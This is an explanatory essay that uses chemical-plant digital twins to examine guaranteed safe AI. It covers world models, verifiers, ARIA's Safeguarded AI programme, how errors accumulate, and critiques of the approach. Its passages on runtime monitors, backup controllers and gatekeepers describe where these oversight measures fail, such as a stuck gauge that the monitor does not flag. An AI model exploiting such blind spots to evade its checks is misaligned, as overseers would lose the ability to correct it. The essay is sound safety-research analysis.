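# What process plant digital twins show about certifying advanced AI against world models

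## What are plant digital twins, and what does it mean to certify AI against a world model?

A process simulator is a program that calculates the flows, temperatures, pressures and compositions inside a chemical plant, refinery or power station. Some simulators describe unbuilt plants, and others describe a specific existing plant. Engineers at the existing plant use operating data to keep the simulator matched to it, and they use the simulator to make decisions about the plant. This second kind is now usually called a digital twin, though the practice is decades older than the name.

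A group of AI researchers has proposed a similar approach for advanced AI, called guaranteed safe AI. Before an AI system acts, a mathematical model of its surroundings would predict the effects, and a proof would show that those effects stay within agreed limits. The approach depends heavily on the quality of the model, and nobody has long experience of relying on such models for general-purpose AI systems. Plant engineers have long relied on mathematical models of physical systems, so their record is worth examining.

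### Inside a process simulator

A distillation column is a good example, and one that separates benzene from toluene is about the simplest. Benzene boils at about 80 °C and toluene at about 111 °C, so the vapour from a boiling mixture is richer in benzene than the liquid. The column repeats this small enrichment many times. A heater at the bottom, the reboiler, sends vapour up through a stack of perforated trays. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product, and the rest, the reflux, runs back down over the trays against the rising vapour. Nearly pure benzene comes off the top and nearly pure toluene off the bottom.

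A simulator of this column starts from balances. Number the trays from the bottom. Let M be the amount of liquid on a tray, L and V the flows of liquid and vapour that leave it, and x and y the fractions of benzene in each. For any tray except the one where the feed enters,

d(Mₙxₙ)/dt = Lₙ₊₁xₙ₊₁ + Vₙ₋₁yₙ₋₁ − Lₙxₙ − Vₙyₙ

Benzene builds up on the tray at the rate it arrives, in liquid from above and vapour from below, minus the rate it leaves. The energy balance has the same form, with heat content in place of benzene. A steady-state simulator sets these build-up rates to zero and solves for the state in which nothing changes. A dynamic simulator lets them vary and calculates how the column changes minute by minute.

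Mass and energy balances are about as certain as anything in engineering, but they cannot determine how much benzene the vapour carries. For that the simulator needs physical property data, which chemists have measured in laboratories. For benzene and toluene a short formula comes close:

y* = αx / (1 + (α − 1)x)

Here y* is the benzene fraction in vapour at equilibrium with the liquid, and α, the relative volatility, is about 2.5. A liquid that is half benzene gives off vapour that is about 71% benzene. For mixtures that behave less simply, such as ethanol and water, the engineer has to choose among several property methods that can give different answers.

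Real trays fall short of equilibrium because vapour and liquid do not touch for long enough. Engineers describe the shortfall with an equipment equation and a tray efficiency, the share of the ideal enrichment that a tray achieves. If vapour arrives at 60% benzene and would reach 71% at equilibrium, a tray with an efficiency of 0.7 brings it to about 68%. For the reboiler, heat flow equals a coefficient times the surface area times the temperature difference, and the coefficient falls as dirt collects on the tubes. Published correlations give rough values for the efficiency and the coefficient, which engineers then adjust until the simulator reproduces the plant's measurements.

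A distillation column with 40 trays and five components gives 13 equations per tray, or 520 in all, not counting the reboiler, the condenser or the controls. Some parts of the model are more reliable than others. The balances hold everywhere, the property data hold over the range in which they were measured, and the fitted parameters hold for this column in its present condition. Plant-model mismatch is any difference between what the model predicts and what the plant does. It can come from the parameters, as when the tray efficiency is out of date, or from the structure, as when the liquid foams and no equation describes foam.

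### What plants use their models for

Engineers first used process simulators for design. An engineer runs a steady-state simulator to decide how many trays a column needs, how wide it must be and how much heat it will need, and compares the cost of the alternatives. The plant doesn't exist yet, so the engineer can't check the results against it and adds a margin to the design.

Operator training needs a dynamic model. The trainee sits at a copy of the control-room screens while an instructor simulates a pump failure or a loss of cooling water, and the simulated column responds. Control testing uses much the same equipment without a trainee. Before a plant starts up, engineers connect its real control software to the simulated column and look for mistakes, such as a controller that opens a valve when it should close it.

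In the remaining uses, the model runs alongside the working plant. A soft sensor is a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from easily measured ones. A laboratory may take hours to report the purity of the benzene, while a thermometer on a tray responds at once. At a fixed pressure, the boiling temperature of a two-component mixture depends on its composition, so a few tray temperatures give a usable running estimate of purity.

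Model predictive control (MPC) uses a dynamic model, often a simple linear one that engineers fit to the column's response to small test moves. Every minute or so the controller predicts the purity ŷ over the next N steps and looks for the changes in reflux and heating, Δu, that minimize

Σ (ŷₖ − r)² + λ Σ (Δuₖ)²

where r is the target purity and λ sets how strongly to discourage abrupt moves. The search must also respect limits on valves, flows and pressures. The controller makes only the first of the planned moves, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation, so fresh data can correct a moderately wrong forecast before the error grows.

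Real-time optimization (RTO) runs more slowly, every few hours, and usually uses a more detailed model. The software fits the uncertain parameters θ (such as tray efficiency) to recent data, then chooses the operating settings u that maximize profit, subject to the model equations f(x, u, θ) = 0 and the operating limits g(x, u) ≤ 0. The most profitable point usually lies on one of those limits, such as the greatest vapour flow the column can take before liquid stops draining down it. RTO passes the result to the MPC as targets.

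People disagree about which of these models count as digital twins. Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, trace the idea to the simulators of NASA's Apollo programme and the first definition to a 2010 NASA roadmap. They follow a common classification based on how data moves. People enter data into a digital model by hand. A digital shadow receives it automatically, and a full twin also sends changes back to the equipment. By this strict definition, an RTO system that writes its own targets is a twin, a soft sensor on a display is a shadow, and a training simulator that engineers update once a year is just a model. Industry uses the term more loosely, which does little harm when discussing reliability, since an outdated model can mislead an operator as well as a controller.

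A twin can also run on a neural network instead of physical equations. Zech and David describe a twin of a port structure for which engineers first built a detailed physical model. That model was too slow for live use, so they trained a neural network on its output to give predictions in real time. The network approximates the physical model, which is itself an approximation of the structure, and the same construction appears in the proposals for AI.

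### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), written by seventeen researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, sets out the framework. Testing can reveal dangerous behaviour, but finding none shows little about untested inputs. The paper notes that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers want advanced AI to meet the kind of standard that regulators apply to aircraft and nuclear power stations, with the risk quantified and supported by an argument that others can check.

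The framework has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs change its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. It issues a certificate that others can check.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to run the benzene column. The specification might demand that the pressure at the top never pass a stated limit, or pass it with a probability below one in ten thousand. The world model would be something like the simulator, with ranges or probabilities attached to whatever the engineers do not know exactly. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), writes the guarantee in roughly this form:

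for every starting condition C in the set I, P(the trajectory is unsafe | C) ≤ p

The words "for every" matter because a proof has to cover all starting conditions, including the infinitely many feed compositions between 40% and 60% benzene, while a test campaign samples only some of them.

A barrier certificate, which Dalrymple lists among the kinds of proof that could serve, covers infinitely many cases with a finite argument. It is a function B of the column's state that is zero or negative at every permitted starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and never increases along any motion the model allows. A column that starts in a permitted state therefore cannot reach an unsafe one, because B would have to rise. Finding such a function may be very hard, but confirming that it satisfies the three inequalities is much easier. An untrusted AI system can therefore do the search while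 a small, well-understood program checks the result.

The specification can also limit harm directly. Dalrymple's example compares two runs of the world model, one with the AI controller acting and one with it doing nothing. The probability that a person is harmed in the first run but unharmed in the second must stay below 10⁻⁴. This test can only be as good as the model's predictions for both runs, including the one that does not happen in reality.

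This is why Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification, and to over-approximate them where feasible. An over-approximation allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. If the true tray efficiency lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the model lets it take any value in that range, so a proof that holds for the whole range also holds for the true value. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the specification. For the column's pressure limit, it must include a loss of cooling water, a blocked vent line and water in the feed, and whoever builds the model must already know a good deal about columns to include them.

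The framework's own examples require very different world models. Translating software between programming languages requires a set of conditions on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can do. Medical diagnosis requires a model of the human body and of the environmental causes of disease. Stabilizing the climate requires a model of climate dynamics under various interventions.

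### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if somebody managed to build it. Their scale runs from 0 to 5. Applied to an AI system that operates the benzene column, it looks like this:

- Level 0 has no world model. The developers train the controller on old operating logs and deploy it. Whatever it assumes about columns stays hidden in the training data and the code.
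- Level 1 uses a trained black box as the simulator. A neural network learns from the logs to predict the next hour, and the verifier takes its predictions as the behaviour of the column. Nobody can read off why it predicts what it does.
- At Level 2 a machine learns a probability distribution over many causal models of the column. People can test the result by checking that it gives enough weight to models they already know, such as the textbook tray equations.
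- At Level 3 human experts audit the causal models in full. Chemical engineers go through each equation, and through the probability range for each uncertain parameter, and sign off on them. AI may have helped to write them.
- Level 4 demands a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. The model may be coarse, giving only a temperature band for each tray, but the proof shows that no motion the laws of physics permit ever leaves the predicted bands.
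- Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. "The controller never commands the steam valve beyond 80% open" is such a property. It concerns only what the controller puts out, so no fact about columns can make it false.

The valve example shows how little Level 5 can express, so it is less ideal than it may look. Whether 80% steam is dangerous depends on the column. Without a model of the column, a proof can relate the controller's inputs to its outputs, but not to what then happens in the column. Dalrymple and colleagues give the same reason why most interesting specifications need a world model.

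They also estimate the level each construction method would reach. Language models that write probabilistic programs could reach Level 2, 3 or perhaps 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. Learning a distribution over theories from data reaches Level 2, or Level 4 if the model passes further checks. The authors put models that engineers write by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. That last estimate seems generous for an ordinary process simulator. Engineers can read and audit its equations, which points to Level 3, but its fitted tray efficiencies are not derived from the laws of physics. Many plant models also predict a single value with no range around it, so they fall short of Level 3 in that respect.

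A single system may mix levels, with rigorous models of its own sensors and weaker ones of the people around it. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a deliberately loose model that lists things a person might do, without probabilities. The verifier would have to prove the system safe for each. They also want a monitor to watch the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup controller that can take over. A plant engineer would find that arrangement familiar. The main dispute about the framework is whether anyone can make world models accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety argument rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

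### ARIA's programme and its change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the largest attempt to put the idea into practice for which figures are public. The agency committed £59 million over four years in its launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), with Dalrymple as director. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper". Frontier AI models would help people write world models and specifications, and human teams would audit every change. Other AI models would search for proofs, and a third group would train a controller in a form that proofs could handle. Only a controller with a checked certificate would go into service. The programme divided the work into three technical areas: scaffolding (the modelling language and proof checker), machine learning, and applications.

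For the first applications, Dalrymple wanted problems that are "known in principle", meaning that science already understands them and people can measure them in enough detail, and "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences at the start do not cause large errors in the forecast. Each problem also needed an existing method to beat. Candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. These criteria would easily admit a distillation column but exclude the economy as a whole.

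Dalrymple also made a political argument for the programme. If it could show that AI under such guarantees was feasible within about 15 years, and would yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime, the main developers might find it in their interest to agree to take that path together. He called this the most aspirational version of the plan and supported it with a simplified game-theoretic model.

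In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited bids for the machine-learning area, offering a single £18 million grant to a UK non-profit with strong governance and security. The deadline was 1 October, but ARIA made no award. In a 28 November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had beaten expectations all year, so many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no team would win, and ARIA stopped after its chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't.

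ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of its application projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end. Its programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan made sense while it was possible that developers would not release high-risk models openly, but the agency now considers that hypothesis falsified.

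Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In the second version of the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to tools that let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified software and models. She thinks timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely than before, and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on targets that range from the containment of AI agents to the code on Android devices. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA also invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then attack that software.

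The stated reasons for the change do not include any failure of world models of physical systems, and the agency stopped most of that work before it could produce much evidence either way. Industrial process control remains on Ammann's list of possible later domains, along with power electronics and water treatment. Software is an easier place to start because people wrote the rules of programming languages and can state them exactly, whereas the tray efficiency of a column has to be measured. Ammann is more cautious still about climate, epidemics and the wider economy, and suggests that verification there may have to check models for consistency rather than correctness. For now, evidence on how well a model of a physical system performs over years of use has to come mostly from outside the programme.

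### How the two halves match

The plant model corresponds to the world model, and the limits on pressure, temperature and purity correspond to the safety specification. The verifier has no good counterpart. The nearest is engineering review, a much looser procedure than a proof, in which experienced people compare the model with data and with each other's judgement and decide whether it is good enough for its purpose.

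Plant models also differ in purpose, since companies built most of them to save money or to train people. Control testing is the use closest to safety work, but it is testing rather than proof. Industry typically values a twin for benefits like those Zech and David report from General Electric: 10–20% lower maintenance costs, 20% less unplanned downtime and 15% better energy efficiency. When control fails, the plant relies on protection layers, such as relief valves and automatic trips, which work independently of the twin. An RTO model can therefore be badly wrong about conditions the column never enters and still pay for itself every year. A safety proof, however, requires the model to hold wherever the AI system could take the plant. Some of the errors in the plant record thus reflect what owners were willing to pay for, and a model built for proof from the start might do better.

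| | Process plant | Guaranteed safe AI | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the surroundings | Plant model: balances, property data, equipment equations, fitted parameters | World model | Close, though many plant models give one value where a world model should give a range or a probability |
| What is acceptable | Operating limits on pressure, temperature, flow and purity | Safety specification | Close for physical quantities, poor for a concept such as harm |
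| Check | Engineering review | Verifier | Loose: a review ends in a judgement, a verifier in a checkable certificate |
| Main purpose | Lower costs, higher output, trained operators | Proof that a system stays within its limits | Different |

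## What does a guarantee made against a model say about the real world?

A verifier can prove that every behaviour the model allows is safe, and that proof stays correct whatever the plant does. To conclude that the plant itself is safe, somebody also has to show that it never behaves in a way the model rules out. No proof can fully establish this, because it is a claim about actual pipes, valves and feedstock. The evidence for it comes from measurement and experience, and any guarantee about the plant is only as strong as that evidence.

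Let F(x) be the set of states the plant could be in one step after state x, and let F̂(x) be the set the model allows. If F(x) lies inside F̂(x) at every state the plant can reach, and no path the model allows is unsafe, then no real path is unsafe. A model that meets the first condition is called an over-approximation. Nobody can check that condition at every state of a real plant, so one option is to assign a probability to its failure.

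### How small errors add up

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a very simple example of how a guarantee made against a model can carry over to the real world. If a proof covers n steps, and there is reason to believe the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the system meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

To derive this, let Aₖ be the event that the model is right at step k, meaning that the plant's next state is one the model allows. While the model stays right, the plant follows a path that the proof covers. The probability that it stays right throughout is

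P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

Each factor after the first is conditional, so ε must bound the chance of an error at a step given that no earlier step had one. An ordinary per-step error rate would be enough if errors at different steps were independent, but real errors are often related. Suppose a model covers two steps and is wrong at exactly one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The error rate at each step is 50%, so the formula gives at least a 25% chance of no error, but the true chance is zero.

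A weaker bound survives any pattern of dependence. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the probability of safety is at least 1 − nε. In the coin-toss case this correctly gives zero. The two bounds hardly differ while nε is small, and they separate over long periods:

| Period, in one-minute steps | n | (1 − ε)ⁿ for ε = 10⁻⁶ | 1 − nε for ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε needed for 99% |
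|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 60 | 0.99994 | 0.99994 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One day | 1,440 | 0.9986 | 0.9986 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30 days | 43,200 | 0.958 | 0.957 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One year | 525,600 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

With one-minute steps, an ε of one in a million per step means an error about every two years. That is too often for a 99% guarantee over a year, which requires at most about one error per century. Longer steps don't help, because the model has sixty times as long to go wrong in an hour as in a minute.

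The 0.59 bound counts every model error as harmful, though most errors in a plant model probably do no damage, so the figure does not mean that the plant has a 41% chance of an accident. But the proof covers nothing after the first error, and from then on safety depends on luck and other safeguards.

Many world models predict probabilities instead of a set of permitted states, so "wrong at this step" needs another definition for them. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, studied pairs of probabilistic systems that can each match any move of the other to within a probability of ε. They proved that the probability of any event with a deadline of k steps differs between the two systems by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, and that no smaller bound holds in general. If a model matches the plant to within ε and gives the column a 0.5% chance of passing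 its pressure limit within k steps, the true chance is at most 0.5% plus that amount. Without a deadline, the bound rises to 1 for any ε above zero, so it guarantees nothing.

The result also depends on how closeness is measured. Bian and Abate show that under a more direct definition, which other researchers have used, even a tiny error per step can produce complete disagreement within two steps about whether the system reaches a given state. When a controller chooses actions, the two systems must match for every choice it could make. An error rate measured in ordinary operation may therefore greatly understate the error for an AI system whose search for better settings leads it to the places where the model is wrong.

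ε also depends on errors outside the equations. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since errors also enter through observations, memory, evaluation and the execution of actions. For example, a perfect equation for a column gives the wrong answer if the pressure gauge feeding it reads low.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless a verifier approves it again. This makes each proof easier, but the risk of error still accumulates. If each daily certificate independently has a 0.9986 probability of holding, the probability that all of them hold for a year is about 0.6. Renewal improves that probability only if each new certificate uses a better model, or if the check catches errors before they do harm.

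### What a wider model costs

A simple tank shows both what over-approximation can do and what it costs. The tank has a cross-section of 10 m², and the liquid stands 3 m below the rim, which leaves room for 30 m³. Liquid flows in at 2.0 m³ per minute and out at 1.9, and either figure may be off by 0.1 in either direction. With h for the level,

10 × dh/dt = inflow − outflow

A model that uses only the central values predicts a gain of 0.1 m³ per minute and an overflow after 300 minutes. An over-approximation lets the inflow vary from minute to minute between 1.9 and 2.1 m³ per minute, and the outflow between 1.8 and 2.0. The fastest possible gain is 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3 m³ per minute, so the tank cannot overflow in less than 100 minutes, however the two flows vary within those ranges.

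Suppose an operator checks the tank once an hour, and the model supports a certificate that the tank will not overflow between checks. Then debris blocks the outlet and the outflow drops to zero, which the model does not allow. At an inflow of 2.1 m³ per minute, the tank overflows in about 14 minutes. The proof was correct, but the model allowed the net flow to be at most three times its central value, and the blockage made it 21 times that value.

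The blockage is also the kind of event that ε must include. If the outlet blocks once in ten years on average, ε is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ per minute, and the guarantee for a year falls to about 0.90, even if the flow ranges are otherwise correct.

An engineer can lower ε by widening the model, but a wider model permits less. To be safe for an hour, the tank needs enough free height to take an hour of the worst gain the model allows:

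| What the model allows | Worst gain (m³/min) | Time to overflow from 3 m | Free height needed for one hour | Part of the 3 m left to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central values only | 0.1 | 300 min | 0.6 m | 2.4 m |
| Each flow ±0.1 | 0.3 | 100 min | 1.8 m | 1.2 m |
| Each flow ±0.2 | 0.5 | 60 min | 3.0 m | None |
| Each flow ±0.1, outlet may block | 2.1 | 14 min | 12.6 m | None |

Doubling the tolerance on the flows uses up the whole 3 m. Once the model includes a blocked outlet, the verifier has to reject hourly checks at any level in that range. The proof would succeed again if the owner limited the inflow to 0.5 m³ per minute, a quarter of normal. Checking every ten minutes would also work, and would leave 0.9 m of usable range. With either option, the owner accepts lower throughput or more labour in return for safety, and faces the same choice each time somebody adds another fault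 to the model.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis and attended the workshop where researchers drafted the guaranteed safe AI framework. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because developers who could not show that an AI system was safe now have to show that a world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

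The arithmetic in the tank example contains no errors, but the argument still depends on the tolerance of 0.1 and on the outlet staying open. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), which favours verified models written as readable programs, acknowledges that exact verification moves the gap between model and reality. The remaining errors are in the specification and in perception, the step that turns sensor data into the model's symbols.

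Still, moving a problem can make it easier. One proposal that Hatfield-Dodds criticizes would require a DNA synthesis machine to prove that each sequence it makes is safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote that proposal and the 2024 framework, replies in a comment under Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the idea was much narrower. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. Omohundro also argues more generally that engineers already cope with a complicated world by designing things that simple models describe well.

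The permitted list does make the task smaller. The proof now concerns a machine that people built, and a board judges harm by considering a finite number of sequences one at a time. The guarantee still depends on the board, which can be wrong, but people have some experience of dealing with that problem. However, the machine cannot make a new sequence until the board has approved it. The framework paper's own example is more ambitious, and Omohundro's answer does not work for it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent that verifies whether a given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a bound, using a world model that relates molecular structure to disease.

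Applied to the tank, Omohundro's advice would be to fit an overflow pipe that can carry 2.1 m³ per minute to a safe place. The proof would then depend on the inflow staying within a limit and the pipe being clear, and it would no longer matter why the outlet might fail. This is a good argument for designing plants and AI deployments around what people can prove. It helps less where nobody can redesign the existing surroundings.

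### Poor models and missing data

Andrew Dickson, whose objections Ammann quotes and answers, argues that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, formal verification covered the internal design of its software, but not the descent, the success of the mission or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson adds that a prover would need detailed data on the starting state of the relevant part of the world, and that guarantees would cover short periods at best.

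Ammann replies that a model has to be accurate but need not be exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true without anyone knowing the exact temperature. She says the same about starting data, and for the tank this works well. If the gauge is accurate only to within 0.2 m, the free height could be as little as 2.8 m. The guarantee still holds, but the worst-case time to overflow drops from 100 minutes to 93.

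A guarantee made against a model would not last in a system that magnifies small differences. If the uncertainty about a state doubles every hour, it grows about a thousandfold in ten hours, and a range wide enough to be sure of containing the true state soon contains almost every state. Ammann accepts a limit of this kind. The domains she recommends fit Dalrymple's criteria for ARIA's first applications, and she considers the approach unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended.

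Ammann's evidence that simplified models can be good enough is weaker than her argument. She cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. However, a robot can misjudge a few balls and still win, and as Ammann notes, the spring model has no certified error bound.

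Biology is a harder test, and Dickson and Ammann disagree about what a model of it needs. Dickson holds that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann thinks it is enough to check each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. This method would also forbid some useful gene therapies, a loss comparable to the tank's lost 3 m. It avoids simulating the body but covers only one route to harm. A sequence that makes bacteria produce a toxin could pass, because the toxin needs no virus to enter a cell. Like the blocked outlet, that route is dangerous because it lies outside the model, and modelling surface proteins more precisely would not reveal it.

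Dickson overstates the advocates' claim in writing that they expect proofs of a 0% failure rate for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replies that the framework lets the specification include a probability of harm. Ammann distinguishes several strengths of proof. A proof may establish that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of passing a limit. The weakest kind shows only that an estimate would become correct with unlimited computing, not how far off the present estimate is. These replies answer the complaint about 0% but not the one about simplified models, because a 1% bound also holds only in the model.

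Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the physical machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware. These can confirm that a certificate belongs to a particular controller and that nobody has altered it, but not that a contractor installed the valve specified in the drawing.

### Putting the uncertainty into the model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues first answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself. The guarantee then weakens automatically where knowledge is poor.

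*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate risk when several theories fit the data and one of them is right, but we don't know which. Following the majority of theories could miss a danger that only the right one predicts. It is safer to rely on the most pessimistic theory, with some allowance for how plausible each one is. The method gives each theory a prior weight, updates the weights as data arrive, and picks the theory for which weight times predicted harm is largest. That theory's prediction becomes the risk estimate.

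In the tank example, an engineer might consider two theories: that the outlet never blocks, or that it blocks on 1% of days and every blockage causes an overflow. The engineer starts with weights of 99% and 1%. After 100 days without a blockage, the weight of the second theory has fallen to about 0.4%, and a weighted average puts the risk of an overflow tomorrow at about 0.004%. The cautious method puts it at 1%, because the first theory predicts no harm and so scores zero, which means the method uses the second.

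Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent observations of an unchanging process, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk. Their bounds for dependent observations hold only with some probability. All of their bounds require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a weight above zero. If it is missing and the observations are independent, the weight concentrates on the candidates statistically closest to it, which can be badly wrong about harm. If the engineer had left out the second theory, the estimated risk would be zero, and every quiet day would seem to confirm that estimate.

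The reply therefore works for uncertainties that somebody has thought of. For the rest, a developer can reserve some probability for the model being wrong in a way nobody has listed, as ε does in the per-step bound. That probability has to come from judgement or from records of how often similar models have been wrong, because it cannot be derived mathematically.

### Watching for errors

The framework's monitor and backup controller offer a further defence against a wrong model, and they work well for the tank. In the model, the level can change by between −0.01 and +0.03 m per minute. With a blocked outlet, the level rises by about 0.2 m per minute, so a decent gauge shows the problem within a minute.

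Ammann describes a design that exploits this, the black-box simplex architecture. The verifier has to prove only that, over the next couple of steps, a conservative backup controller could still bring the system back, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. If the inlet valve takes two minutes to close and detection takes one, the tank can gain at most 6.3 m³, or 0.63 m of height, before the flow stops. The remaining 2.37 m is available for use, even though the outlet can now block at any time in the model. Hourly checks under the same model would have needed 12.6 m. Dickson's complaint that guarantees may cover only short periods is much weaker here, because the backup needs only a few minutes.

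The proof now depends on the valve and the gauge. If the gauge sticks, it shows a constant level, which is within the range the model allows, so the monitor raises no alarm while the tank fills. The design also works only if harm develops slowly enough for the backup to act and there is a safe state to retreat to. Closing the inlet protects this tank but may cause trouble in the unit that feeds it.

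Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a case where a monitor alone could react too late. A warehouse delivery robot that has learned mostly from the main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data include none of the forklifts that drive there. The monitor might not detect the mismatch until a forklift is already close. Delgrange proposes that the verifier track where data support the model and mark the shortcut as uncertified until there are enough data. This seems right, but it is still a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that existing methods that build verification into learning either assume an accurate model or fail to scale to large problems.

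Hatfield-Dodds also favors monitoring, but comments under Ammann's reply that it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", but combining the two makes engineering sense because the guarantee is conditional. With the one-minute steps and an ε of 10⁻⁶, the guarantee for a year rises from 0.59 to about 0.995 if the monitor and backup catch 99% of model errors and return the system to a certified state each time. Most of that improvement depends on the 99% figure, which comes from tests of the monitor rather than from a proof, and those tests can include only the kinds of error that the testers thought of.

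### The impossibility theorems

A separate objection comes from the theory of computation. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly general AI systems infallibly, completely and in reasonable time. The argument relies mainly on Rice's theorem of 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether that program has the property.

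Considering only finite hardware does not avoid this problem. Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem rules out an algorithm that covers all possible finite configurations at once. A verifier can in principle check one finite system by exhaustive search, but the search may take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has around 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any computer to go through.

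Other papers find related limits. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the claim in its title as a theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) attributes a limit on verification to the fact that individual cases can contain more information than a fixed formal system can describe. More computing power would not remove this limit.

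These results are less of a problem for the framework because a gatekeeper does not have to decide every case. It must be right when it approves something, but it can reject anything it cannot prove safe, including some systems that are safe. This gives up completeness, one of the three properties in Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, and reduces usefulness, as with the wider tank models. Developers can also follow Omohundro's advice and choose designs that are easy to verify, like the tank, which needed only one subtraction.

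Gumbau Mezquita's argument is stronger when it concerns AI systems that rewrite themselves. A certificate for one version does not cover the next, and no general algorithm can tell in advance which changes preserve safety. Even so, a gatekeeper could keep the old version running until there is a proof for the new one. Whether this is practical depends on how often the system changes and how long the proofs take.

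*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that a uniform guarantee for an agent across every possible goal becomes vacuous, because a few hard goals weaken it for all the others. It also shows that the accuracy of an agent's implied world model can be certified for particular transitions. In one case study, the agent has to find a key and open a door, so the transitions that matter are those on the way to the key and the door. The guarantee does not cover transitions that have not been certified.

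The theorems about verifiers concern how hard the proof is. They would hold even if the world model were perfect, so they cannot show whether world models can be accurate enough.

### What other methods assume

Dalrymple and colleagues make two further arguments on accuracy. One is that every safety argument, including one based on testing, rests on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit. In their example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, which suggests a low failure rate on the same kind of road. That estimate may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

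This argument succeeds against anyone who rejects world models and trusts testing alone. A regulator who reads "outflow between 1.8 and 2.0" can ask what happens if the outlet blocks, but a record of a thousand trouble-free days would not lead them to ask that. The argument does not show, however, that all methods depend on equally risky assumptions. The overflow pipe works if the inflow stays within a limit and the pipe is clear, while a proof based on the tank's flows must also be right about everything that could affect the outlet.

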